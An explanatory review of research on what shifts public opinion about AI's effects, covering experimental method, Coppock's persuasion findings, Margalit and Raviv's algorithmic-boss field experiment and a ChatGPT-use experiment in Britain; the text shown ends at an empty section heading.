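# What changes people's beliefs about the effects of AI: personal experience, arguments, forecasts and party cues

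## How researchers tell whether a message or an experience changed a belief

Public opinion on artificial intelligence (AI) includes what people expect AI to do to jobs, families and societies, how much it worries them, and what they want governments to do about it. Political scientists, psychologists and communication researchers study how these views form and, increasingly, what changes them. Possible influences include using a chatbot, watching software do one's own job, reading an expert forecast and hearing a party leader take a side. The views concern effects ranging from lost work and unfair automated decisions to existential risk, the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction or permanently takes control away from humanity.

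What changes people's beliefs about the effects of AI matters for AI oversight, because elected governments need some public support to impose oversight and keep it. Oversight here means the rules, testing, audits and public bodies that constrain how companies build and use AI. Most of the relevant experiments date from 2023 to 2025, when AI systems were weaker and the public was less concerned, so each result describes opinion at the time of the study.

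To show that a message or an experience changed someone's belief, researchers need to know what that person would have believed without it, which nobody can observe directly. Someone who began using a chatbot in 2024 and was more anxious about AI by 2026 also lived through two years of news, conversation and politics, any of which might have caused the change.

### Belief, worry, policy support and action

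A bookkeeper who expects AI to eliminate most bookkeeping jobs within ten years holds a factual belief, whether or not it is correct. She may not worry about it, because she retires next spring. If she does worry, it may be for herself or for younger colleagues and the country at large. Political scientists call the second kind of worry sociotropic concern. She may still oppose new regulation because she thinks it would fail. Or she may favour regulation but never write to a legislator or change her vote over it, because other issues matter more to her. The importance she gives an issue relative to others is called its salience.

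Surveys often blur the differences between what people think about AI, what they feel about it and what they do about it. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025), a review for the Centre for the Governance of AI, separates the three. It draws on a database of about 1,800 survey questions from 218 studies conducted between 2014 and 2023. The vast majority of the opinion questions in the database concern only what people think, so researchers know much less about people's fear of AI, or how they act on AI, than the number of polls suggests.

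If an experiment raises the share of people who expect AI to cause mass unemployment, researchers still need to measure support for regulation separately, because a change in one may not change the other. *Do Belief Systems Exhibit Dynamic Constraint?* (Coppock and Green, 2022) tested this kind of link on other political issues, in experiments with ordinary citizens and political elites. Changing one attitude did not necessarily change related ones, even among people whose opinions usually go together.

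### The influences under comparison

Personal exposure means using AI, being subject to its decisions, or feeling its effects at work or at home. There is little reason to expect these experiences to leave the same impression, because a user chooses a tool and can stop using it, while a job applicant rejected by an algorithm has no such control. Arguments, forecasts and party cues reach people second hand. The table gives an invented example of each influence, with a comparison that would help isolate its effect.

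| Influence | Example | A suitable comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Personal exposure: using AI | A teacher plans lessons with a chatbot for a month | Teachers who plan lessons as usual |
| Personal exposure: being subject to AI's decisions | An algorithm refuses a worker a better-paid task | A human manager makes the same refusal |
| Personally salient example: a demonstration or story about the respondent's own job, family or town | An accountant watches AI complete a tax return | Accountants who watch AI do an unrelated job |
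| Information treatment: facts, forecasts or expert statements for a randomly chosen part of a sample | A respondent reads economists' forecasts of unemployment | Respondents who read facts on another subject |
| Abstract argument: general reasoning with no reference to the respondent's life | An essay reasons that people could not control a machine more capable than themselves | An essay on another subject |
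| Party cue: a signal of where a party or its leader stands | A voter learns that Republican leaders back an AI bill | Voters who read about the bill with no party named |

The meaning of a result depends on the comparison group. If accountants who watch a demonstration of AI doing tax work become more worried than accountants who watch nothing, the cause could be the threat to their own work or the sight of capable AI. To separate the two, researchers need to compare them with accountants who watch an equally impressive demonstration of AI doing something unrelated to accounting.

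Researchers cannot run experiments on every influence. They cannot, for example, lay people off to see how it affects their votes. To study job loss and most everyday use of chatbots, they compare people who had the experience with people who did not, or interview the same people before and after. Both methods are weaker than experiments, because people who take up chatbots early probably differ in other ways from those who avoid them, and other events between interviews may also change people's beliefs.

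### What a randomised experiment measures

When researchers can control who sees a message, they randomly assign people either to read it (a forecast of job losses, for example) or to join a control group that reads nothing. They then ask everyone the same question. Because assignment is random, the groups should match on average in age, party, experience of AI and traits that nobody measured. The difference between the groups' average answers estimates the treatment effect.

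Suppose 500 people read a forecast and 500 do not, and that 46% of the readers and 40% of the control group expect AI to reduce the number of jobs. The estimated treatment effect is the difference, 6 percentage points. (Relative to the control group's 40%, that is a 15% rise, which sounds much larger.) A fresh sample of the same size would give a somewhat different estimate. The standard error measures that variation, and here it is the square root of (0.40 × 0.60 / 500 + 0.46 × 0.54 / 500), or about 3.1 points. The 95% confidence interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or about 0 to 12 points. The forecast may have had almost no effect, or it may have changed the answers of about one reader in eight.

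If the true effect were 6 points, an experiment of this size would produce a confidence interval that excludes zero slightly less than half the time. Raising that chance to the conventional 80% takes a little over 1,000 people per group. Comparing subgroups takes even more people. If the same sample is split evenly between Democrats and Republicans, the estimated effect within each party has a margin of error of nearly 9 points either way, and the difference between the two effects has a margin of about 12. A finding that both parties "responded alike" in a sample of 1,000 therefore rules out only large differences between them.

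A researcher who examines many outcomes in many subgroups will find some apparent effects by chance. Preregistration guards against this by having researchers file a dated plan that fixes the main outcome and the analysis before they collect data. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) preregistered *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, which tested whether telling readers that AI wrote a policy message weakens it. They calculated beforehand that they needed 1,500 people for an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference on a 0–100 scale of support. On July 1–2, 2024, they recruited 1,725 Americans through Prolific, an online survey platform, and kept the 1,601 who passed an attention check. Support rose by 9.74 points on average after people read a message. Messages labeled as written by AI were about 1 point less persuasive than those labeled as written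 by a human, with an interval from 2.9 points less to 0.8 points more.

The label result is the more reliable of the two because it compares randomly formed groups. The 9.74-point change is a before-and-after difference, with no control group that read nothing, and the second questionnaire reminded participants of their first answer. Some may have guessed what the researchers hoped to see and answered accordingly, which is called a demand effect. Adding a control group removes the effect of answering the same question twice, but not the pressure a person may feel to give the expected answer after reading a one-sided message. Researchers therefore hide the key questions among unrelated ones, or ask them again days later, ideally under another organisation's name. Delayed follow-up also shows whether a change outlasts the survey, though some participants never return, and the comparison becomes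 less reliable if more of them drop out of one group than the other.

Researchers can also check whether readers believed what they read. In *Conversation Among Critics* (2023), a written discussion of Alexander Coppock's work on persuasion, his fellow political scientist Diana Mutz complained that most survey experiments never do this. Gallegos and colleagues did, and found that 94.6% of the people who saw the AI label believed it. When a forecast about AI changes nobody's opinion, such a check helps distinguish readers who rejected the forecast from those who accepted it but kept their opinions.

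### Rival accounts of how people respond

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, shows how much evidence should change a belief. Suppose a man thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will eliminate most office jobs in his town within ten years. He then reads a report that is twice as likely to appear if this claim is true as if it is false. The report should double his odds from 1:9 to 2:9, which raises his probability to 2/11, or about 18%. The same report should take a neighbour from 50% to 67% and a firm sceptic from 1% to about 2%, so all three would raise their estimates and still disagree.

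In *Persuasion in Parallel*, Coppock (2021) argues that facts and arguments meant to move an attitude in a particular direction shift supporters and opponents of a policy the same way and by about the same amount, so the gap between them stays. The shifts are small, about five percentage points for an op-ed or a video advertisement, and a third to a half of the effect remains after ten days.

Coppock, Emily Ekins and David Kirby had some participants read a *Wall Street Journal* op-ed in which the Republican senator Rand Paul proposed a flat income tax, while a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated a flat tax from 1 to 7. Among 860 people from Mechanical Turk, an online labour market, the op-ed raised support by 1.13 points among Republicans and 0.54 among Democrats. Ten days later, 80% of the Republican effect and 58% of the Democratic one remained. Among 518 policy professionals,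 the initial effects were 0.52 for Republicans and 0.29 for Democrats, though the Democratic estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Less than half remained after ten days.

Coppock argues against theories of motivated reasoning, which hold that people accept evidence that fits their existing view and discount the rest. The most pessimistic versions predict backlash, in which people shown evidence against their position hold it more firmly. Coppock found no backlash in any of his experiments. His critics mostly accepted that, but several thought it was weaker evidence against motivated reasoning than it seems. Andrew Little pointed out that motivated reasoning may merely weaken the effect of unwelcome information. In the example above, a man who wants the claim to be false might treat the report as only 1.2 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. His belief would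 then rise from 10% to about 12%, which is the right direction but much too small a change. John Sides asked how to classify cases in which one party moves two or three times as far as the other. In the flat-tax experiment on Mechanical Turk, for example, Republicans moved about twice as far as Democrats.

Coppock also excludes party cues from his account, because learning that Republicans in Congress support a bill usually raises support among Republican respondents and lowers it among Democrats. Messages and party cues are hard to separate in practice (the flat-tax op-ed identified its author as a Republican), and Sides and Eunji Kim wondered how much political communication arrives without such cues. Sides added that surveys force people to read things they might otherwise skip, and that field experiments probably produce smaller effects. Coppock's account is therefore strongest when people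 are made to read a single message without party cues.

Mutz's book *Impersonal Influence* reviews studies that found personal hardship had little effect on people's politics. Changes in family finances had little effect on votes, and losing a job had little to do with support for policies meant to relieve economic distress. People tend to "morselize" such experiences, treating each as a private event unrelated to public affairs. Her earlier study, *Contextualizing Personal Experience* (1994), combined a national survey with measures of news content from the end of Ronald Reagan's presidency. Exposure to unemployment news appeared to strengthen the link between people's own experiences and their rating of the president. Heavy coverage also made people more likely to infer national conditions from their own.

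This evidence is correlational, and news can also have the opposite effect, replacing what people know first-hand with an impression of the country. *Impersonal Influence* sets out both possibilities. Mutz's argument implies that an illustrator who loses commissions to an image generator may be angry but have no view on regulation until a news story, a union or a politician presents the loss as one of thousands. If Coppock is right, a report on those losses would slightly shift the views of enthusiasts and sceptics alike, even if neither had lost anything.

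### Why asking people whether they were persuaded fails

Pollsters often ask people directly whether something changed their views, without using a control group. Before Alabama's 2017 Senate election, the firm JMC Analytics asked 575 registered voters whether allegations of sexual misconduct against the Republican candidate, Roy Moore, made them more or less likely to support him. Twenty-nine percent answered "more likely". Graham and Coppock (2021), in *Asking About Attitude Change*, doubt that the allegations won Moore any support. They argue that people use such questions to report their level of support, and that these voters meant they supported him despite the allegations. This is called response substitution.

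In May 2018, Graham and Coppock compared people's own reports of attitude change with the results of a randomised experiment. They asked about Tony Cornish, a Minnesota state legislator whom few respondents would have known. When asked directly, 87% of Democrats said that an accusation of sexual harassment made them less likely to support him, and 57% of Republicans said it made no difference. The experiment, in which only some people read about the accusation, showed nearly the reverse. Support fell by 2.01 points on a 7-point scale among Republicans and did not move among Democrats, presumably because few Democrats would have voted for him anyway. Only 53 Democrats and 37 Republicans answered the direct question in that form, but in 12 of 20 comparisons self-reported change had the opposite sign to the experimental effect. The later *Errata on Graham and Coppock (2021)* does not change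 that count.

Graham and Coppock recommend asking people for their present view and then for the view they would have held without the information. This method got the direction of the change wrong in 3 of the 20 comparisons, and it still relies on people guessing what they would have thought. After Donald Trump's felony conviction in May 2024, more than 60% of his existing supporters said the verdict made them more likely to vote for him. Answers to paired hypothetical questions before the verdict had implied that his support would fall by about 10 percentage points. Interviews with the same voters before and after the verdict found almost no change. A poll that asks whether using AI has made people more worried about it has the same problem, since people who were already worried before using it can say yes.

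People's ratings of how convincing a message is do not show whether it changed their beliefs. Dillard, Weber and Vail (2007), in *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages*, pooled 40 cases and found a correlation of 0.41 between how effective people judged a message to be and their attitude. They concluded that such ratings are useful for designing campaigns. But that correlation is between individuals. People who already favour regulating AI will tend to rate a pro-regulation essay highly and to favour regulation afterwards, even if the essay moved nobody. A campaigner choosing between two essays needs to know whether the one with the higher average rating also has the larger treatment effect. Across 151 pairs of messages for which researchers had both measures, it did in only 58%, which is not significantly better than chance.

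For that reason, *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025), which pools experiments on messages written by AI, took from each study the outcome closest to a real change in belief or behaviour. It used ratings of the message only where a study reported no other outcome.

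## Experiments that compare personal experience and information directly

If the findings of Mutz and Coppock hold for AI, a bad encounter with an algorithm will not change a person's view of AI policy, but a few expert comments will change it slightly. Testing both predictions at once requires an experiment that randomly assigns both the encounter and the comments.

Yotam Margalit of King's College London and Shir Raviv of Tel Aviv University ran such an experiment on American workers, starting in February 2023, and published it in the *British Journal of Political Science*. It was a field experiment, meaning that participants encountered the treatments during ordinary activity, in this case paid work.

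### An algorithm as the boss

Margalit and Raviv hired workers on Mechanical Turk. They left out the platform's most active 1%, who do about a fifth of its daily tasks, because they thought these workers might know AI unusually well. The first survey paid $0.80 and asked, among unrelated questions, how strongly workers would support or oppose having a predictive algorithm, rather than a person, make various government decisions.

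The survey ended by offering two more jobs with the same employer, each taking about eight minutes. One job, cataloguing short texts, paid $1. The other, rating comments by their tone, paid $3 and was described as suiting competent people who were good at seeing the bigger picture. Margalit and Raviv wanted workers to prefer the $3 job, and planned to exclude anyone who did not.

Margalit and Raviv invited 2,375 workers to continue. Those who opened the link three days later learned which job they had got and whether a computer algorithm or a named member of the human resources team had made the decision. Some read that the decision maker had found them suitable for the better job, and others that it had found them less suitable. To make such a judgement plausible, the first survey had included questions about a Rorschach inkblot. The researchers actually assigned the jobs at random, and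 both job titles led to the same work, so any difference in how well people did it had to come from what they had read about the decision.

Margalit and Raviv delivered their information treatment through the work itself, which was reading eight expert comments and rating each from very negative to very positive. Some workers rated comments about AI's effects on society, and others rated comments about the future of fashion. Seven of the eight AI comments leaned the same way, positive or negative, and one leaned the other way. The AI comments came from a 2018 Pew survey of more than 900 experts. One expert warned that a system with no data on race can still discriminate through neighbourhood or employment history. Another suggested that AI might judge more consistently than people, who get tired and emotional. Workers then chose the comment they found most persuasive and explained the choice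 in their own words.

Four to seven days later, what looked like a different employer invited them to a survey with a different design. It repeated the questions about government decisions and did not mention the earlier job, so workers had little reason to guess which answers anyone hoped for. Of the 2,375 people invited, 1,502 (63%) completed it. The eight decisions were:

- granting parole
- issuing restraining orders
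- approving immigrants' visas
- allocating food stamps
- placing police patrols
- placing street lighting
- placing homeless shelters
- choosing where to step up enforcement against illegal building

Margalit and Raviv combined the answers into one index of support for using algorithms in public policy.

The researchers set out rival predictions in advance, in a plan filed on February 14, 2023, *The Evolving Politics of using AI-based Algorithms in Public Policy* (2023). People might follow information whatever they thought before, ignore it, or accept it only when it matched their existing view. Contact with an algorithm might raise support through familiarity alone, or its effect might depend on whether the contact went well. The plan called for at least 640 people in the final survey, and the experiment ended with more than twice that number.

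### What the algorithmic boss changed

In the final survey, 73% of workers in the algorithm group correctly recalled that an algorithm had given them the job, and 79% of the other group correctly recalled that a person had. When Margalit and Raviv invited workers to comment on the decision, 36% did, and about three-quarters of those had missed out on the better job. One wrote, "An algorithm doesn't know me personally and can't determine how I will perform." Others made much the same complaint about "Daniel" or "Danielle" from human resources.

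People with an algorithmic boss were less satisfied with their assignment than people with a human one (p < 0.001). They also put in less effort. A companion plan, *The Effect of Algorithmic Management on Work Performance* (2023), had predicted that, but it listed errors as the main measure of performance, with time and mouse clicks as secondary ones. Workers under the algorithm were less likely to spot the comment that leaned against the rest, but that difference is significant only at the 10% level. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that the algorithm made people less satisfied, but only suggestive evidence that it made them worse at the job.

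None of this detectably affected their views on policy. The estimated effect of the algorithmic boss on the index ranged from 0.001 to 0.010, depending on the specification, and none of the estimates differed reliably from zero. The result was the same whether or not workers got the better job, and it was the same immediately after the job and several days later. Since about a quarter of the algorithm group could not recall who had assigned them, Margalit and Raviv also estimated the effect on those who did notice, which was somewhat larger, as expected, but still indistinguishable from zero.

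A null result is informative only if the experiment could have detected an effect that matters. The largest estimate, 0.010, has a t statistic (the estimate divided by its standard error) of 1.351, which implies a standard error of about 0.007 and a 95% confidence interval from about −0.005 to 0.025. The data are compatible with an effect of 0.02 but not with one of 0.05.

### What the comments changed

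Workers who rated positive comments about AI ended up 0.043 to 0.045 higher on the index than workers who rated comments about fashion. Margalit and Raviv call the index standardised, but its units cannot be standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers spread), because standard errors as small as 0.007 would be impossible in those units with only 1,500 people. The index appears to run from 0 to 1, so the positive comments moved the average worker by a little over 4% of its length. This shift is small, but well above the largest effect of the algorithmic boss that is consistent with the data.

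The changes look bigger for single decisions. Workers who read positive comments were 12 percentage points more likely than those who read about fashion to support using an algorithm to decide where to step up enforcement against illegal building, and workers who read negative comments were 8 points less likely. Views on using algorithms to allocate food stamps and place homeless shelters also changed. But support changed most for these three of the eight decisions, and picking out the largest of several estimates tends to exaggerate the true effect, so the small shift in the index is the better summary.

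The eight comments barely changed opinions on using algorithms in decisions about punishing individuals. Before the experiment, support for algorithms was lowest for parole and restraining orders. Raviv's other surveys also show Americans strongly opposed to AI in decisions about punishment, according to the Columbia Data Science Institute, where Raviv was a postdoctoral researcher.

Margalit and Raviv split the sample at the midpoint of prior support. Sceptics who read positive comments became more favourable, and their response did not differ significantly from that of AI's supporters. Supporters who read negative comments became less favourable. These two results resemble Coppock's finding that opponents and supporters move in the same direction. The negative comments, however, had little effect on people who were already sceptical. The pattern held when Margalit and Raviv dropped the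 most opposed and most supportive tenths of the sample, which suggests that it did not arise simply because sceptics had no room left to fall. Overall, the positive comments had the stronger effect. In this experiment, information mainly made people more comfortable with AI in government, contrary to the expectation that informing the public will make it more worried.

Several checks support the view that the content of the comments caused the change. Optimistic comments about fashion did not make workers more favorable toward algorithms, so a good mood does not explain the change. Comments about AI had no effect on views of background checks for gun buyers or quotas for women on company boards. Some workers did the job but skipped the final survey. Margalit and Raviv reran the analysis assuming first that these workers had not changed their minds at all, and then that they had kept all of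 the change they showed right after the job. The main results held both times. Workers who never opened the invitation are less of a concern, because they had not yet learned who assigned them or what they would read.

It is harder to say which comments changed people's answers, because their own reports of what convinced them are a poor guide. Among people who read the positive set, 26% named AI's accuracy as the most persuasive point and 21% named workplace safety. Only 6 or 7% chose the comments about human judges being tired, moody or emotional. Readers of the negative set most often chose racial discrimination (25.5%) and the danger of judging individuals from aggregate data (23%).

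### Does information beat experience?

King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* (2026), a press release of April 1, calls objective information "a major catalyst for changing minds" and says that direct experience has little impact. The experiment does not support claims this strong, because the comments were experts' predictions and Margalit and Raviv deliberately chose sets that leaned seven to one in one direction. The release also says the final survey took place "weeks later", but it took place four to seven days after the job. The Columbia profile credits information from trusted, nonpartisan sources, but the experiment did not vary the source, so it cannot show whether trust or nonpartisanship mattered.

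It would be a larger mistake to conclude that information in general changes beliefs more than experience does. The experiment compared one particular experience with one particular set of texts, and there is no common unit for judging whether participants received equal amounts of each.

The experience was mild, since a worker who missed out on the better job lost two dollars and perhaps some pride. In the Netherlands, by contrast, officials relying on a biased algorithm wrongly accused thousands of families of child benefit fraud, and the government resigned over the affair in 2021. Researchers can't randomly assign people to harm like that. Margalit and Raviv reply that their treatment was strong enough to change how people worked, which does rule out the possibility that nobody noticed or cared. But it takes much less annoyance to make someone work a little less carefully for eight minutes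 than to make them reconsider how the state should make decisions.

The experience was also narrow. Workers read that an algorithm had assigned them a task, while the comparison group read that a person had. The workers did not use an AI system, see one make a mistake or watch one do their job. This is a good test of whether it matters who made the decision, but it does not test whether contact with AI changes people's minds or show how using a chatbot every day affects them. Workers on an online labour platform may also be used to impersonal management, and so may have learned little from having an algorithm as a boss.

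The most serious problem is that the information matched the outcome better than the experience did. The final survey asked whether an algorithm or a person should make decisions about matters such as food stamps and parole. Comments about accuracy, consistency and racial bias are directly relevant to that question, but being turned down for a $3 job is relevant only by analogy. A fairer comparison would need people whom an algorithm had refused food stamps, or a survey that asked about algorithms in hiring.

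Information also had an advantage because the experiment made people read it closely. Margalit and Raviv paid their workers to read all eight comments, judge the tone of each, pick the best and write down why it was convincing. Few people read a newspaper that way, so the same comments would probably have less effect outside an experiment.

Finally, the outcome was support for predictive algorithms in public administration. The survey did not measure whether workers expected AI to destroy jobs, feared it or wanted it regulated. Someone can favour an algorithm for placing street lights and also want strict AI oversight. A change in one attitude often fails to spread to related ones, so the comments may not have changed these other views.

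### Why the algorithmic boss left opinions alone

Margalit and Raviv give three possible explanations for the null result. People may not connect their own encounter with the wider question, as Mutz's work would suggest, especially when no politician or news story has made the connection for them. They may make the connection but judge public policy by its effects on society rather than by what happened to them. Or the experience may affect views only on similar uses of algorithms, so that a worker rejected by an algorithm becomes warier of algorithms in public hiring without changing their mind about algorithms in police patrols.

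These explanations imply different results. If people fail to connect their job assignment with government use of algorithms, a sentence linking the two should produce an effect that the experience alone did not. If they care mainly about society, that sentence should have little effect, but figures on how the algorithm treated all 2,375 workers might have a large one. Responding to the figures would also be more rational, because one disappointing assignment is very weak evidence of how a system performs over thousands of cases. If the experience changes views only about the same use of algorithms, an effect should appear when the survey asks about public hiring. The experiment cannot show which explanation is right. Margalit and Raviv suggest studying people for whom AI has approved or refused a visa, permit or benefit, which would both raise the stakes and bring the experience closer to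 the policy.

They do not see the null result as bad news, arguing that public input on AI policy would be less useful if any loosely related personal experience could sway it. That argument is reasonable for a two-dollar disappointment. It is less clearly right for people with long and serious experience of automated decisions, who may know things that experts don't.

The experiment ran in February 2023, when only 15% of the participants were familiar with ChatGPT and Democrats and Republicans did not differ significantly in their views on AI in policy. Margalit and Raviv suspect that people were open to the comments partly because the subject was not yet partisan, and they warn that this openness may not last. An experience with an algorithm might also mean more to people who have since heard a great deal about AI.

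### Experiments in which experience did as well or better

A smaller German experiment found no difference between the effects of experience and information. Manschein (2023) surveyed working-age adults in late May and early June 2023 for *AI and the Future of Politics*, a master's thesis at the University of Barcelona. One group of 199 people had three minutes to chat freely with a bot built on GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at its launch. Another 226 watched a two-minute video about how the technology could change the work of teachers, lawyers, journalists, authors and programmers. A control group of 327 did neither.

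Manschein expected contact with AI to make people anxious about their status, and so more populist and less keen on redistribution. In the control group, 52% agreed that the will of the people should be the most important principle in politics. Agreement was 12 points higher after the chat and 10 points higher after the video. Neither treatment significantly changed support for a strong leader above the law, for challenging traditions or for reducing the gap between rich and poor, or views on whether companies pay too much in taxes and duties.

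The 2-point gap between the chat and the video is well within the margin of error, which is about 9 points either way for groups of this size. The result suggests that a brief experience and a brief explanation can have similar effects when both concern the same technology, but the evidence for this is weak. The single effect survived a correction for testing several outcomes, but it was smaller when Manschein used the full five-point scale instead of a yes-or-no version. The control group was also much larger than the treated groups, which suggests that more people in the treated groups dropped out or failed the quality checks, and those people may have had different politics. The effect was also on agreement that the people's will should prevail, which is not a belief about AI.

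More recent evidence comes from experiments on other subjects. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built a system that uses AI to help people write a story about their own life after some policy goes wrong. In one experiment, 1,007 adults took part, and participants spent about six minutes writing about waiting 14 months to see a specialist because of cuts to medical training grants. In another, with 894 adults, they wrote about a cyberattack on satellites that disrupted their daily life. Some participants instead read an expert-written story on the same broad subject, and others used the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

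In both experiments, the personalised story made the risk feel closer to people's own lives than the expert story did, by 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations. Its effect on policy views was less consistent. On satellite security, readers of the personalised story supported action more than readers of the expert story, by 0.54 standard deviations, and more than people who wrote about something unrelated, by 0.67. On science funding, the corresponding gaps were 0.16, with a confidence interval that starts at zero, and 0.10, which is not statistically significant. Subtracting the first gap from the second gives a rough estimate of the expert story's effect compared with unrelated writing, about 0.13 on satellite security and none on science funding.

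If the satellite result is right, a personal version of an event can change policy views far more than an impersonal account, provided the event is a direct consequence of the policy. The experience of working for an algorithmic boss lacked that direct link. Prior knowledge also seems to matter. On science funding, the personalised story raised support by 0.32 standard deviations more than the expert story among people who knew little about the subject, but there was almost no difference between the two stories among the rest.

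The comparison is confounded, though, because the expert story about science funding described a girl cured of cancer by a new immunotherapy, not a delayed appointment, and because writing one's own story takes more effort than reading someone else's. Ashkinaze and colleagues also replaced their two policy questions with seven more sensitive ones between the experiments, so the larger effect on satellites may partly reflect better measurement. Participants only imagined these events, so the treatment was an unusually vivid, personally salient example rather than personal exposure.

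### Expert forecasts against an AI coworker

The planned experiment that comes closest to a fair comparison of personal experience and information tests both on the same subject, AI's effect on work. *How Do People Reason about Social Protection in the Age of AI?* outlines the study, which would use representative samples of 3,000 people each in the United States and Germany. Matthias Haslberger and his colleagues chose these countries because their welfare states differ.

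Participants see two videos. One presents experts' predictions about AI's economic effects, and the other simulates a personal encounter with AI, as a helpful coworker or as a competitor. The expert video also has a positive and a negative version, and participants are randomly assigned a version of each video. The researchers then ask about three kinds of social policy: compensation (which would include benefits for people who lose work), investment (such as retraining) and steering (influencing how the economy adopts the technology). They also vary who pays and who benefits, and whether the question is about a concrete measure or an abstract goal.

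Haslberger and colleagues expect expert information to matter more for abstract steering policies, and direct experience to matter more for concrete compensation, where people can see their own interest. If they are right, which influence is stronger depends on the policy. Margalit and Raviv's null result would then be unsurprising, since their survey asked whether algorithms should allocate food stamps but not how generous benefits or job protection should be. No results from Haslberger and colleagues' study were public as of early December 2026.

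If everyone sees both videos, the experiment can show the effect of replacing a hopeful forecast with a gloomy one, or a coworker with a competitor, but not how either video compares with seeing no video. Suppose half of each country's sample sees each version of a video and about half of respondents favour a given policy. The estimated effect of either video then has a margin of error of about 3.6 percentage points either way, and the difference between the two effects has a margin of about 5 points. The experiment could easily detect that both videos work without showing which has the larger effect. Because the encounter is simulated on video, the results also will not show how months of working beside a real system affect people's views.

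## What happens to people's views when they use a chatbot

*Rage Against the Machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024) reports an experiment in which British adults did three office-style tasks with or without ChatGPT, then answered questions about AI, their jobs and the welfare state. The fieldwork ran from 19 to 28 July 2023, before most workplaces had adopted generative AI.

The researchers could not yet build ChatGPT into a survey, so they needed people who already had an account. The polling company YouGov asked 34,211 people that spring and found 5,350 with accounts, about one in six. Two-thirds of the 1,041 working-age adults who took part were men, and nearly four in five had a degree. Most were novices. 30% used ChatGPT at least once a week, and 23% said they never used it. The researchers weighted the answers to correct for imbalances in the sample.

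They asked 504 people, chosen at random, to use ChatGPT for the tasks and told the other 537 not to. Everyone improved a harsh, error-filled email about a workplace dispute, judged the persuasiveness of two texts for and against a universal basic income, and answered questions about a difficult passage adapted from a law school admission test. The median participant took 28 minutes, and the best tenth of each group earned a bonus.

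Haslberger and colleagues preregistered the prediction that using ChatGPT would make people fear more for their jobs, think worse of AI and favour more progressive social policy. They based this on a common view among political economists that people support the welfare state as a form of insurance. On this view, workers who see technology threatening their jobs want better benefits and retraining because they may soon need them.

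The table compares the two groups' views on jobs and AI. The changes are in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

| Respondent thinks it likely, or agrees, that | Control group | Change among ChatGPT users |
|---|---|---|
| They will lose their job for lack of technology skills, or to someone with better ones | 9% | +0.2 (−3.3 to 3.7) |
| AI, software or a robot will replace them | 19% | −2.7 (−7.4 to 2.0) |
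| People like them will benefit from AI | 62% | +8.8 (3.1 to 14.5) |
| AI products have more benefits than drawbacks | 49% | +7.5 (1.4 to 13.6) |
| Government should limit some forms of AI | 67% | −8.3 (−14.2 to −2.4) |
| AI poses a serious threat to humanity | 49% | −10.2 (−16.3 to −4.1) |

Users were no more afraid for their jobs. The intervals rule out a rise of more than about 4 points on the question about skills and 2 points on the question about replacement by a machine. Users' opinion of AI improved, contrary to the prediction, and the share who saw AI as a threat to humanity fell by about twice the shift that Coppock usually finds after an op-ed.

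That is a large change for half an hour of office work, especially since a tool's ability to fix an email is weak evidence either way about whether AI threatens humanity. Participants were probably generalising from a pleasant experience, or giving answers that seemed to suit the tool they had just been paid to use. They answered within minutes of finishing the tasks, so the experiment cannot show whether the change lasted even a week.

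Haslberger and colleagues think their estimates are conservative, because the control group also had accounts and knew roughly what ChatGPT could do. Complete novices might have been more impressed. But many people who had not opened an account by spring 2023 probably distrusted the technology and might have reacted differently.

### Why users also moved left

The ChatGPT users favoured more progressive social policy than the control group, as the researchers had predicted. On a five-point scale, their average support for government ensuring training for everyone who wants it was 0.21 points above the control group's 4.13. Support was also 0.14 points higher for guaranteeing jobs and 0.13 points higher for ensuring a reasonable standard of living for the unemployed, though these two estimates are significant only at the 10% level. Users also placed themselves 0.33 points further left on an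 11-point political scale. Haslberger and colleagues suspect that users who had just endorsed several left-wing policies described themselves in a way that matched those answers, so their ideology probably had not changed.

If users did not fear for their own jobs, a wish to insure themselves against job loss cannot explain why they wanted more from the state. Haslberger and colleagues propose a sociotropic explanation, in which users expected to gain from AI themselves but wanted the state to help others who might lose their jobs through no fault of their own. This is plausible, because people often expect AI to affect others more than themselves. In Pew survey data analysed by the Phoenix Center, a US think tank, roughly three in four employed Americans thought AI would greatly affect workers in general, while about a third thought it would greatly affect their own jobs.

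The evidence for this explanation is indirect, though. The researchers did not preregister it, and they did not ask participants whether they worried about other workers. The closest questions were about AI's overall benefits and its threat to humanity, and ChatGPT users became more optimistic on both.

The researchers also asked participants to write, in their own words, what mattered most in dealing with AI's effects on the labour market. They excluded 38 answers that AI had probably written, nearly all from the ChatGPT group, and used a statistical model to sort the rest into themes. Job losses, retraining and income support made up about a third of what people wrote. This theme's share was 1.3 percentage points lower among ChatGPT users than in the control group, while the share about the limits of current AI was 1.4 points higher. Both differences are tiny, but if using ChatGPT had made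 people think about displaced workers, they should have written more about them. Haslberger and colleagues suggest that users may have been less worried that large-scale help would be needed, which would make their greater support for such help harder to explain.

The effects also differed between groups, and some of these differences look like self-interest. Among people without a degree, 14% of ChatGPT users thought they would probably lose their job for lack of technology skills, against 6% of the control group. Among graduates, the figures were 8% and 11%. People without degrees also moved further towards supporting job guarantees and towards the political left. Women who used ChatGPT were less worried about losing their job for this reason than women in the control group (7% against 13%), and about 0.3 points less supportive of helping the unemployed. Men who used it were slightly more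 worried (10% against 8%) and about 0.3 points more supportive. In both comparisons, the groups that became more worried wanted more from the state, as the insurance theory predicts. This is weak evidence, because only 213 participants had no degree and the question about replacement by a machine shows no such pattern.

The tasks may have contributed, because ChatGPT users judged the arguments about a universal basic income with the chatbot's help. If its assessments were more favourable to the idea than people's own would have been, users could have come to support welfare more without thinking about the effects of AI. Repeating the experiment with texts on an unrelated subject would test this.

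*Does AI change what people expect from government?* (2025), the University of St.Gallen's summary of the study, cautions that the results reflect mid-2023. The researchers think workers may see more risk to their own jobs as companies use AI more widely and it becomes clearer who gains and who loses.

### A short chat and a guided hour

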